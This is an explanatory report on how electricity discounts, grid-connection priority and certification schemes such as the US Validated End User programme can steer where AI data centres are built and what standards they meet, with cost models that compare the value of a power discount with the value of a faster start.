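# Electricity tariffs and certification schemes as tools for steering data-centre location and compliance

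## How data centres pay for electricity and how a price can carry conditions

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. It uses electricity day and night to run and cool the computers. Electricity is one of its largest running costs, and governments control part of the price. Some governments therefore offer cheaper power to data centres that are built in preferred locations or that meet a standard for efficiency, clean power, security or the origin of their chips. A lower electricity price, levy or tax on such terms is a conditional discount. Somebody has to check that the facility meets the condition, and certification is a way to do this.

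The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year by the end of the decade, double the current level (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The projection comes from the Stated Policies Scenario in the agency's latest annual outlook, published in November 2026. This scenario counts policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments keep their pledges (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). The agency's April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, put use in 2025 at 485 TWh and projected a slightly lower rise, to 950 TWh.

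These amounts are modest globally. Total electricity use was 28,200 TWh in 2025 and should reach 33,600 TWh by 2030, according to the IEA forecast in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share would thus rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and they would account for just under a tenth of the growth. But the load is very concentrated, so a government that wants to steer the industry faces a fairly small number of very large decisions. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, or about 540 megawatts (MW) each.

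### The parts of the bill

A large customer buys electricity on a tariff, the schedule of prices and contract terms for power or for use of the grid. The bill includes an energy charge, network charges, policy levies and tax. The energy charge pays for generating the power. Network charges pay for the high-voltage transmission lines and local distribution wires, and often depend on the customer's peak demand as well as its total use. Policy levies fund government programmes, such as the British contracts that guarantee clean generators a fixed price.

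In *Every cloud has a silver lining and a solar farm and battery*, Reid, Solia and colleagues (2026) put the energy charge at 50–60% of an Australian industrial customer's bill and network charges at the remaining 40–50%. They give no separate figures for levies or tax, so the split is rough, and a data centre with an unusually steady load may pay a smaller network share than a factory does. Still, the network share limits how much a discount on network charges can reduce the bill. If network charges are 45% of the bill and the authority in charge of them waives a third, the bill falls by 15%. Waiving them entirely would reduce the bill by 45%, the most that authority could offer.

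Different public bodies hold the different parts:

| Part of the bill | Who can change it in Australia's main market | Who can change it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Mostly the wholesale market; ministers and the Australian Energy Market Commission shape its rules | Mostly the wholesale market; the government shapes its design |
| Network charges | The Commission writes the pricing rules; the Australian Energy Regulator applies them | Ofgem, the energy regulator |
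| Policy levies | Federal and state parliaments | The government, through energy legislation |
| Tax | The federal parliament | Parliament, on the Treasury's proposal |

Reid and colleagues describe a bill introduced in New South Wales in August 2026 that would let the state depart from national rules on network pricing and make data centres pay for the network infrastructure they need. Where a market sets the energy price, the energy charge is the hardest part of a data centre's electricity costs for a government to influence. The government can pay the customer a rebate or, if it owns a power company, tell the company to sell electricity at a low price.

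Electricity prices for large users are usually quoted per megawatt-hour (MWh), which is a thousand kilowatt-hours. One megawatt of load running all year uses 8,760 MWh. A 100 MW data centre running at full load all year therefore uses 876,000 MWh, so every £1 off the price per MWh saves it £876,000 a year.

### Four ways to attach a condition

A location discount lowers the electricity price for a data centre that builds in a particular place. In Britain, Scottish wind farms often produce more power than the lines running south can carry. The system operator then pays some of them to turn down and pays power stations south of the bottleneck to make up the difference. Electricity customers bear these "constraint costs". A data centre in Scotland can reduce them by using the power locally, so in November 2025 the government promised data centres in certain AI Growth Zones, areas it designates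 for such projects, a discount in line with the savings. CMS's *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025) gives the maximum discount for a hypothetical 500 MW site as £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in North East England. If the government calculates the savings correctly, other customers lose nothing, because the data centre's discount comes from savings it created. Without such savings, other customers or taxpayers have to fund the discount.

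A discount for meeting a standard can apply anywhere in a country, as with France's lower electricity tax for data centres that meet energy-efficiency conditions. Meeting the standard is voluntary in practice, because an operator that finds it too expensive can pay the ordinary price and keep operating.

Some Chinese provinces impose a surcharge on data centres that fail an efficiency standard, and their operators must then improve, pay, close or move. A discount and a surcharge of the same size create the same gap between compliant and non-compliant sites, but a price usually exists already, so they lead to different bills. If that price is £70 per MWh, a £10 discount for compliant sites leaves them paying £60 and the rest £70, while a £10 surcharge on non-compliant sites leaves compliant sites paying £70 and the rest £80. The two would produce the same bills only if the surcharge were added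 to a price of £60. The discount costs the government money and attracts operators, while the surcharge raises money and gives operators a reason to build elsewhere.

The last instrument is a faster grid connection, which a government or grid operator can offer without changing the price of electricity. It shortens speed to power, the time between choosing a site and receiving electricity there. The IEA suggests that grid operators give quicker connections to data centres that agree to cut their demand when the grid is under strain. Britain plans to reserve grid capacity for projects that the government deems "strategic", including data centres in AI Growth Zones, and to give them priority for capacity that cancelled projects release. Faster connections don't appear as a subsidy in any budget, but moving one project forward can delay others when the queue is long. According to CMS, the demand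 with contracts to connect to the British grid rose from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 in June 2025.

Plenty of rules for data centres fall outside these four. Many large-load tariffs at American utilities, with their long contracts and exit fees, exist mainly to stop a big customer from leaving unpaid costs with the utility. In July 2026 Australia's federal government announced a legal duty for large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of connection costs. The Australian Energy Market Commission has also recommended a reward, in the form of a streamlined connection process for data centres that sit beside existing renewable generation and storage, connect along with new storage or other back-up capacity, or offer to vary their demand.

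### Which computing can move

None of this affects location unless the operator has a choice of location, and that depends on what the computers are for.

Training an AI model means running a very large calculation over a body of data, often for weeks or months. The data goes in at the start and the finished model comes out at the end, with no user waiting for a reply, so it makes little difference whether the nearest city is 50 kilometres away or 3,000. A training cluster is hard to split up, however, because its chips exchange results constantly during the run and have to be close to one another.

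Other services are latency-bound, meaning that they fail or become unpleasant to use when signals take too long to arrive. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip to a site 3,000 kilometres away takes at least 30 milliseconds, plus any delay from switching equipment. That is too slow for high-speed trading or for databases that must always keep two copies identical, and it is a nuisance in some online games. Users would hardly notice the delay with a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer. Much of the work of running finished AI models can therefore move as well, unless a law or a client's contract requires the data to stay in a certain country.

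The new sites are also much larger than the old ones. Most existing American data centres draw 1–2 MW or less, while new requests for a grid connection generally exceed 100 MW and can approach a gigawatt (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026, *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers in the United States*). Australian data centres have mostly been in cities and suburbs, but Reid and colleagues observe that rural sites are now being considered for larger facilities holding data that need not be near its users.

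An electricity discount can influence where a company puts a data centre before construction begins. Once the company has built the halls and paid for the substation, a discount can still change how it runs the site but will seldom persuade it to move.

### What a data centre can comply with

"Compliance" has at least four meanings in this field, and the easiest of them to measure is efficiency. The usual yardstick is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. The minimum is 1.0. For two sites with the same computers:

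Site A: 100 GWh for computing + 50 GWh for cooling and other overheads; PUE = 150 ÷ 100 = 1.5  
Site B: 100 GWh for computing + 20 GWh for cooling and other overheads; PUE = 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2

An inspector can learn from the ratio only that Site B wastes less on overheads. Suppose Site B installs better servers that do the same work with 80 GWh, while its overheads stay at 20 GWh. Its total consumption falls from 120 to 100 GWh, but its PUE rises to 1.25. It would then lose a discount that required a PUE of 1.2 or lower, despite using less electricity.

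Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. At a WUE of 1.0, either site above would use 100 million litres a year. Evaporative cooling generally saves electricity but consumes water, so improving PUE can worsen WUE, and a rule that covers only PUE may increase water use.

ISO 50001, by contrast, is an international standard for energy management systems. Outside auditors check that a company measures its energy use, sets targets and keeps improving. The standard does not require a particular PUE, so Site A and Site B could both hold the certificate.

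Clean power depends more on contracts and certificates than on engineering. The hard question is usually additionality, which is whether the buyer's contract caused anyone to build generation that would not otherwise exist. For this reason, Australia's energy ministers want certificates from new renewable generators, though Reid and colleagues note that it remains open whether generation must match consumption hour by hour. Security means protection against physical and digital intruders, which an electricity meter cannot measure. Chip origin concerns purchasing, specifically who made the processors and in which country.

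Evidence about one of these conditions may not apply to another, because compliance costs differ so much. Better cooling lowers the electricity bill, so an operator may install it even without a discount. Guards and secure hardware bring no such saving. Chips are often the most expensive thing in the building, and a rule on their origin may leave the operator with slower processors that need more electricity for the same work. A discount large enough to change an operator's choice of cooling system could therefore be far too small to change which chips it buys.

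Conditions also differ in when they can be checked. Pre-certification means approving a facility or operator against a standard before it receives a benefit such as cheap power, a permit or chips. An authority can inspect a security plan or a chip order in advance, but it can only estimate the PUE of a building that has never run, and must measure it once the building is operating.

### Judging what a discount achieves

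The but-for share is the share of subsidised investment that would not have come without the subsidy. If ten data centres take up a discount and two of them came because of it, the but-for share is 20%. If the discount costs the government £10 million a site, it spends £100 million in total, or £50 million for each data centre the discount attracted. Nobody can observe the but-for share directly, because it depends on what companies would have done without the discount.

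Leakage is the movement of activity, and of its emissions or risks, to places a rule does not cover. If a strict rule cuts data-centre consumption in one country by 100 GWh, but 60 GWh reappears abroad on a grid that emits twice as much carbon per kilowatt-hour, total emissions rise. Such a difference between grids is plausible. Kitson reports IEA projections for 2030 in which renewables meet around 70% of data centres' electricity needs in the European Union, while natural gas supplies about 60% in the United States and coal nearly half for AI data centres in China. Leakage and the but-for share also have a common cause, because operators who will readily move for a discount will generally do the same to escape a surcharge.

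Cost shifting means that other customers or taxpayers pay costs that a data centre causes or is excused from paying. It can happen even when the data centre gets no discount. The IEA observes that operators often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building gradually. If a utility builds for 500 MW and the site draws 250 MW, someone has to pay for the unused half. A discount also doesn't always shift costs. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of £100 million a year and its customers use 10 million MWh, so they pay £10 per MWh towards those costs. If a new data centre uses 2 million MWh a year at a discounted £5 per MWh, it contributes £10 million and the charge for everyone else falls to £9. But if the grid company must spend an extra £20 million a year on lines to serve the data centre, that charge rises to £11.

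## Cost models: how much a discount is worth to an AI data centre

A conditional discount changes what an operator does only if the operator gains more from it than it gives up to qualify. Over a year, that means:

Value of the discount > cost of compliance + extra cost of the site + cost of delay

The cost of compliance depends on the condition attached to the discount. The extra cost of the site includes things like longer fibre links or a higher starting price for electricity. Delay is a one-off loss, so the operator has to spread it over the years in which it expects to receive the discount. If the qualifying site would get power sooner than the alternative, the delay cost is negative, which counts in the site's favour.

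The left-hand side is easy to calculate:

Value per year = discount per MWh × capacity in MW × 8,760 hours × average load

For the largest British discount, £24 per MWh in Scotland, and a 500 MW data centre that draws 80% of its capacity on average:

£24 × 500 × 8,760 × 0.80 = £84 million a year

*Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the saving for a site of this size at up to £80 million, which is consistent with an average load of 76%. But load can be far lower. Yue Hao, a grid-company engineer cited in the newsletter chinapolicy's *the AI+ energy action plan*, reports that data centres in north-western China reach only 30% of their planned load by their fifth year. At 30%, the Scottish discount would be worth £32 million.

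### Electricity beside chips and buildings

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year in total. It assumes that the owner is an American hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud computing on the largest scale, and that the servers are Nvidia GB200s. Epoch converts purchase costs into yearly costs with a capital recovery factor, which accounts for the life of the equipment and the cost of finance. The factor is 0.24 for servers, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

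Electricity's part of this follows from Epoch's inputs, which are a price of 8.34 cents per kWh, a PUE of 1.14 and 71% utilisation:

1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh = $591 million

That is 7% of the total. The total rises to about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, so electricity's share could be from 5% to 8%.

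Estimates for other sites and chips are similar. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW American data centre would, over three years, spend $4 billion on construction, $5.6 billion on hardware and just under $600 million on electricity. In its series *Compute in America*, the American think tank IFP put the capital cost of a data centre using Nvidia's older H100 chip at $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the electricity at 5% of that. The highest ratio of running costs to capital costs comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), where a rack of 72 chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and $190,000 a year to run.

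| Source | What it covers | Electricity cost | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1 GW of computing equipment | $591 million a year | 7% |
| ChinaTalk | 400 MW site, three years | Just under $600 million in all | 6% |
| IFP | One H100, four-year life | About $560 a year | 5% |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | One 72-chip rack | $105,000 a year | 10%, if the rack lasts five years |

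At a PUE of 1.14, a 500 MW grid connection leaves about 440 MW for computing equipment. That capacity would cost $3.7 billion a year at Epoch's rate, or £2.9 billion at $1.30 to the pound. The Scottish discount is worth 3% of this annual cost. If a rule on security or chip origin reduced the site's computing output by 5%, the operator would lose more than it gained from the discount, even before any spending on guards or chips.

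An efficiency condition is easier to meet. If the site draws 400 MW on average and the operator improves its PUE from 1.3 to 1.2, it needs about 31 MW less. This saves £17 million a year at Epoch's electricity price, and the operator still receives most of the discount.

### The speed-to-power study

The cost of delay can be much larger than any of these amounts. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the continental United States in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. They divided the country into 4,317 hexagons and modelled the same AI training centre at the middle of each. In their main case, the centre has 100,000 H100 GPUs (graphics processing units) and needs about 131 MW of power. Local weather determines how much cooling the building needs in each hour of the year.

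The study compares four ways to power the site: the grid, at each state's industrial electricity price, and three off-grid systems, each of which must meet the full load in at least 99% of hours. One off-grid system is a gas plant with diesel backup. The other two use solar panels with batteries. The first solar version converts its output to alternating current, which the grid uses. The second keeps everything on direct current, which panels, batteries and chips all use, so it avoids the cost and losses of conversion and is 18% cheaper on average.

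Newkirk and colleagues first work out the cost of each kilowatt-hour over the life of the project, with future costs and output discounted at 7% a year. They then add the value of the computing lost before power arrives:

Speed-adjusted cost = (capital cost + running cost + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The cost of lost computing is the number of idle GPU-hours times $2.40, the market rent for an H100 in May 2025, because a company that got less value than that from an hour of its own chip would do better to rent the chip out. In the model, solar takes two years to build and gas takes about four, mostly because turbines are scarce. The wait for a grid connection ranges from two and a half years in New England to four and three-quarters in California.

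The effect on a site in south-eastern Colorado is dramatic:

| Power supply | Time to power | Cost per kWh, electricity only | Cost per kWh with lost computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries, direct current | 2 years | $0.29 | $0.73 |
| Solar and batteries, alternating current | 2 years | $0.37 | $0.82 |
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | $0.17 | $1.26 |

Gas starts out 12 cents cheaper than direct-current solar but ends up 53 cents more expensive. The Scottish discount is worth about 3 cents per kWh. Grid power in Colorado costs under 8 cents, less than any of the three, but the wait for it is four years.

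Across the country, direct-current solar has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. The grid does well in East Texas and Georgia, where power costs less than 6 cents and the wait is three years, and in Maine, where power costs twice as much but the wait is the shortest in the country. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar's share falls to about 55% and gas's rises to 35%. At the median location, solar and the grid break even at a rent of $1.61 per GPU-hour, and below that an operator would do better to wait for the grid.

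Some of the assumptions favour solar. The model treats land as freely available, yet one modelled Californian site needs 447 MW of panels to supply 65 MW, or about 1,900 acres at the study's ratio. Some of the protection equipment for direct current is not yet on the market. The study also leaves out rented gas turbines, which companies already use to start early. Other assumptions favour the grid, since the grid price excludes the cost of any new lines and substations the data centre requires. The waiting times come from power plants that applied to feed the grid, because nobody collects comparable figures for large customers.

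These doubts mostly affect the comparison between power sources. The value of a discount depends mainly on the assumed $2.40, especially on whether an operator loses all of it when a site is late.

### A month's delay against ten years of discount

By the study's ratio, a 500 MW site holds about 380,000 GPUs. Renting them out for a month brings in $669 million (£514 million), as much as the Scottish discount is worth over six years. But an operator that expects the delay can put off buying the chips and the building, so it loses only its profit. An H100 rented at $2.40 an hour all year brings in about $21,000. Subtracting IFP's figures for the cost of the data centre and power leaves a profit of $9,200. If customers pay for only 70% of the hours, the profit falls to $2,900.

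The operator loses even less if it can move its chips to another site and leave only the building idle. At ChinaTalk's construction cost of $10 million per MW and Epoch's factor of 0.13, the idle building costs £42 million a month.

| What the operator loses | Loss per month | Delay that would cancel ten years of discount |
|---|---|---|
| All rent | £514 million | 7 weeks |
| Profit, with every hour sold | £225 million | Under 4 months |
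| Profit, with 70% of hours sold | £71 million | 1 year |
| Use of the building only | £42 million | 20 months |

The table ignores interest. Including it would shorten the delays in the last column, because the discount arrives gradually. The row that applies depends on whether power or chips are scarcer. An operator that has chips but no power to run them is close to the top row, while one still waiting for its chips may lose nothing from a late connection. The British government calls getting timely grid connections the "single biggest blocker" for AI Growth Zones, which suggests that power is scarcer than chips there.

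Rents have also risen since the study's figure. H100s rented for $2.74 per hour in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The rental price of the newer B200 was $9.52 per hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). IFP gives the B200's peak draw as 1,000 watts, so at Epoch's electricity price and PUE, running the chip for an hour uses less than 10 cents of electricity. Halving that cost would save the operator half a per cent of the rent.

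### Alibaba's 5 billion yuan

Chen reports in *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* that Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centres, describes low electricity prices as the most decisive factor in the company's choice of Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. Wang estimates that putting a 1 GW data centre in a cheap region instead of a developed coastal one saves about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year.

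The estimated saving of 5 billion yuan a year looks high. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) puts the yearly consumption of a 1 GW site at 8.8 billion kWh, which assumes full load all year, and the price in Ulanqab at 0.30–0.35 yuan per kWh. Saving 5 billion yuan on that consumption requires a price difference of 0.57 yuan per kWh, so the coastal site would have to pay about 0.90 yuan per kWh, or just over 1 yuan at 80% load. ChinaTalk puts the average Chinese industrial price at only 6 cents, or 0.40 yuan, and compared with that average, a site in Ulanqab would save between 0.5 and 0.9 billion yuan a year. Cooling may explain some of the difference, because a data centre on the warm coast needs more electricity for it. Even so, 5 billion yuan is probably the saving compared with the most expensive locations, where few operators would have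 built.

If the figure is right, though, the incentive is much larger than the British one. It comes to $84 per MWh, almost three times the Scottish discount and about what Epoch's American data centre pays in total for its power. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates the capital cost of an existing Alibaba site with 169 MW of computing equipment at $6.4 billion, or $38 billion per GW. Applying Epoch's server factor to all of that capital gives an annual cost of $9.1 billion per GW, and the saving is 8% of this.

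The delay term may also be close to zero in Ulanqab. Caixin Global gives typical construction times of 6–12 months in China, 12–24 in the United States and up to 30 in Europe, and says that a prefabricated data centre in Ulanqab can be ready in 100 days. If every candidate site can have power by the time the building is finished, delay drops out of the inequality and the electricity price matters much more. But power isn't available that quickly everywhere in China. In chinapolicy, Wang Zesen, a researcher at a State Grid institute, describes computing centres that take eight months to build and substations that take three to five years.

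### Where electricity weighs more

An older cloud data centre already has its grid connection, so the operator can qualify for a discount without delay. Its servers also use much less power; Newkirk and colleagues put the draw of an AI server at 10–20 times that of a traditional one. The amount a data centre pays for electricity per unit of computing depends on its PUE as well as the price. *Location-Robust Cost-Preserving Blended Pricing for Multi-Campus AI Data Centers* (2025) uses ten hypothetical sites with prices of about 9–18 cents per kWh and PUEs of 1.2–1.6. Multiplying each site's price by its PUE gives an effective price of 11–29 cents for each kWh that reaches the computers. Likewise, a discount of 3 cents per kWh is worth 3.6 cents at a PUE of 1.2 and 4.8 cents at 1.6. The least efficient buildings therefore gain most from a discount, but they also have to spend most to pass an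 efficiency test.

Colocation operators rent out space and power to customers who bring their own computers. They don't pay for chips, so electricity is a much larger share of their costs. A building that costs $10 million per megawatt of capacity works out to $1.3 million per megawatt a year with Epoch's factor. Electricity at 80% load and Epoch's price adds $580,000 a year, or 31% of the two combined. The Scottish discount would save $219,000 of that. If we assume, for illustration, that the operator's profit is 10% of its revenue, the discount would roughly double that profit.

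That holds only if the operator keeps the discount. Where the lease passes electricity costs on to the customer, the customer gets the discount, and for a customer with a hall full of AI chips it is worth the same 3% as before. A discount that a government intends for the operator could therefore go to a customer to whom it makes little difference.

If chips were cheaper, electricity would be a larger share of a data centre's costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates the hourly cost of a chip that costs 120,000 yuan and lasts three years. Depreciation is $0.64, electricity $0.08 and maintenance $0.06, so electricity is 10% of the total. If the chip's price and maintenance cost both halved, electricity's share would be 19%. Once the chip was fully depreciated, it would be 57%. Epoch's estimate of the yearly cost per megawatt has fallen from $10.8 million to $8.5 million with newer servers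 and updated prices. Delay would also cost less if rents fell along with chip prices, but rents rose during 2026, so delay has not become cheaper.

### When price steers and when access does

The value of a quicker grid connection can be expressed as a discount on electricity. Over ten years at 80% load, the 500 MW site uses 35 million MWh. If the operator sells every hour of computing, starting a year earlier is worth £2.7 billion in profit, or £77 per MWh. Epoch puts the average American electricity price at about £64 per MWh, so ten years of free electricity would be worth less to this operator than starting a year sooner. If it sells only 70% of its hours, the earlier start is worth £24 per MWh, the same as the largest British discount. The British package also promises to cut the time to power by up to five years, which is the more valuable part of the offer for an operator with chips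 ready to install.

Operators should therefore accept fairly demanding conditions in return for speed. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes experiments in which AI clusters reduced their power use while doing real work. Such sites could offer flexible demand in return for a quicker connection, as the IEA suggests, and the grid operator would not have to build for the hours when the grid is most strained. Giving up 1% of hours for ten years loses the operator about five weeks of computing, so the exchange is worthwhile if it brings the connection forward by more than that. IFP wants the American government to offer faster access to energy in return for security commitments, and the sums support the idea. Security that cost 5% of the site's yearly budget would cancel out the Scottish discount, but over ten years it would cost £1.5 billion, a little over half the profit from starting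 a year earlier at full use.

An operator receives its grid connection once, so it has less reason to keep its promises afterwards unless the contract lets the grid company reduce or withdraw the supply. A discount applies to every bill, and the government can stop paying it in any year when the site fails its inspection. Discounts are therefore the better tool for holding an existing data centre to an efficiency standard that costs little to meet.

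Price can also steer new sites if they would all get power at about the same time, as they may in parts of China. A company then weighs the discount only against the costs of compliance and of the site, and a gap as large as Wang's could determine where it builds if its users can tolerate the distance. A government with a long connection queue can offer faster connection, which is worth more than a discount, but only while the queue lasts.

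## Rules and proposals for approving facilities in advance

An operator receives a grid connection, a permit or a shipment of chips before the data centre starts running. A government that wants something in return must therefore judge the facility on plans and promises, then find a way to check that the operator keeps them.

A pre-certification scheme needs a written standard, evidence from the applicant, usually the operator, that it meets the standard, and an assessor to judge that evidence. The assessor can be a government official or a private auditor like those who check ISO 50001. Approval must bring a benefit that the applicant could not get as quickly or cheaply without it, or nobody will apply. Inspectors must also return after the site opens, and the authority must be able to withdraw its approval, because otherwise the operator could stop complying once certified.

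The most complete example of advance approval is in US export control, where approved facilities get access to chips. Chips cost an AI data centre far more than electricity does, so this access is worth more to an operator than any discount on power.

### The Data Center Validated End User programme

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides who may export advanced AI chips and to which countries. Normally an exporter applies for a licence and waits for a decision. In 2007 BIS created an alternative, Validated End User (VEU) status. A foreign company that passes one review can then receive approved goods without further licences. Until 2024 VEU status covered only China and India.

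BIS opened its Validated End User programme to data centres in October 2024. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the aim was to make exports to trusted operators quick and reliable. A data centre could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, such as China. Many countries were therefore eligible. By IFP's count, the United States added 43 countries to its chip controls in 2023, many of them in the Middle East.

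Either the data centre or its exporter could apply. Applicants had to list the controlled goods the site needed and, unless the law forbade it, the site's current and potential customers. They also had to disclose any dealings with organisations on American sanctions and military lists.

BIS asked each applicant for its own security plans. The applicant described the physical protection of each location, such as round-the-clock monitoring, and the rules on which employees could enter the building or log in to its systems. An information security plan covered cybersecurity, logging, personnel vetting and incident handling. The applicant also estimated how much computing each intended use would require and explained how it would keep out equipment from banned suppliers. This approach suits an industry whose sites differ widely, but applicants could not know beforehand how much security would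 be enough.

To qualify, a company needed its national government to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. These assurances were needed because a facility's physical security cannot stop the host government from seizing the building or refusing inspectors entry to the country.

A committee of officials from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments, chaired by Commerce, then reviewed the application, according to BIS's invitation to companies to apply. The committee could ask for a site visit before deciding. If it approved the application, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted goods and any conditions, such as keeping out people working for organisations of concern.

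BIS could also use the letter to limit how much computing power the operator provided to such organisations. It otherwise had little power to restrict the renting of chips over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS had taken the view in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore use, in a foreign data centre, chips that it could not have imported. By making approval conditional, BIS could get an operator to accept a restriction that was not in the general rules.

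Approval under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* replaced only the individual licence. Refused applicants could still apply for ordinary licences, so they lost little beyond the effort of the paperwork. Approved operators gained time because they didn't have to wait for each licence. On the earlier estimates, a 500 MW site that can sell every hour of computing loses £225 million in profit for each month it starts late. If approval saved such a site one month, it would be worth almost three years of the largest British electricity discount.

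The operator then had to report to BIS by 15 January and 15 July each year, providing an inventory of its chips, a description of how it was using them and a list of its customers. It could use the chips only at its own facilities, and could move them within the country only to another of its approved sites. American officials could inspect the site and its records, and BIS could suspend or revoke approval in whole or in part.

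Under one clause, the conditions attached to the chips ended if the government later stopped requiring a licence for them. Any such scheme works only while the restriction it offers exemption from remains in force.

### The stricter version that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world and limited where companies could send them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the rule split the validated end-user (VEU) programme for data centres in two. A National VEU was approved for a particular country, while a Universal VEU, which had to be headquartered in the United States or a listed ally, could build in many countries under one approval.

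Universal status limited where a company could place its AI computing power. A company from one of the listed countries could place at most 25% of it outside those countries, and at most 7% in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits applied to all of a company's chips, so approval for a site abroad depended on where its other sites were.

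The security standard also became much more specific. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* prohibited windows in server areas and required either 24-hour guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The site had to meet security requirements in line with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified data in the cloud, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country. They also had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in those countries.

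Some requirements protected the AI models inside the building. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. BIS required operators to limit how fast data could leave through every route that led to the weights of the most advanced models. If a thief could extract them in six months or less at the permitted speed, the operator had to close that route to everything except a narrow, reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each:

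1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds = about 63 kilobytes per second

A few hundred people reading a chatbot's replies at once receive about that much text, so any popular service would have fallen under the stricter requirement.

BIS (2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the main security paragraphs. On 13 May 2025, it announced that it was rescinding the rule. The most detailed security standard that any government had written for foreign data centres was therefore never tested in practice, and nobody knows how many operators would have thought the benefit worth the expense.

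### Legal status in late 2026

Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that a year after the announcement, the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. A draft replacement, which would have required foreign companies to invest in the United States, went to other departments for comment in late February 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that it then disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation.

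The AI Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but it is unclear whether the data-centre programme survived. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that BIS removed the programme's framework from the regulations, but Gayed writes an investment newsletter, which is weak support on a point of law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes the removal of "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS's summary of its own rule does not mention the programme. The AI Diffusion Rule amended the programme but did not create it, so rescinding the amendments could have either restored the October 2024 version or been part of abolishing the programme.

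It is also unclear whether any data centre ever won approval. The government created export filing codes for both types of user, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, but this does not show that anyone used them. An approved data centre would be named in a public supplement to the regulations. BIS has removed three companies from that list, the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, but they made chips and belonged to the older general programme. The data-centre programme is useful as a design, although it has no record of results.

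The November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence.

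| | October 2024 programme | January 2025 version | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can avoid individual licences | Approved data centres | Approved companies, for one country or many | In five named countries, companies with American headquarters |
| What they must show | Security plans, customer lists, assurances from the host government | A detailed security standard, with a yearly outside audit | Their nationality, with reports from the exporter |
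| Control on remote use | Limits in the approval letter | No training of the most advanced models for customers from outside listed countries | Licence needed above a set amount of computing |

The exemption is easy to administer, because officials can establish where a company has its headquarters without a site visit. But it doesn't reward security, since a Malaysian operator needs a licence however well it guards its building and an American operator is exempt even with ordinary locks. It is a weaker way to raise standards at foreign sites than the 2024 programme, even if it does more to stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

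### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed a similar bargain inside the United States in early 2025. The federal government would mark out Special Compute Zones for AI clusters of at least 5 GW, around 50 times the size of the largest then running. Suitable sites include federal land, where local authorities have less control, and coal plants about to close. The government would shorten environmental review, use emergency industrial powers to resolve equipment shortages, and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to security strong enough to resist hackers working for foreign states.

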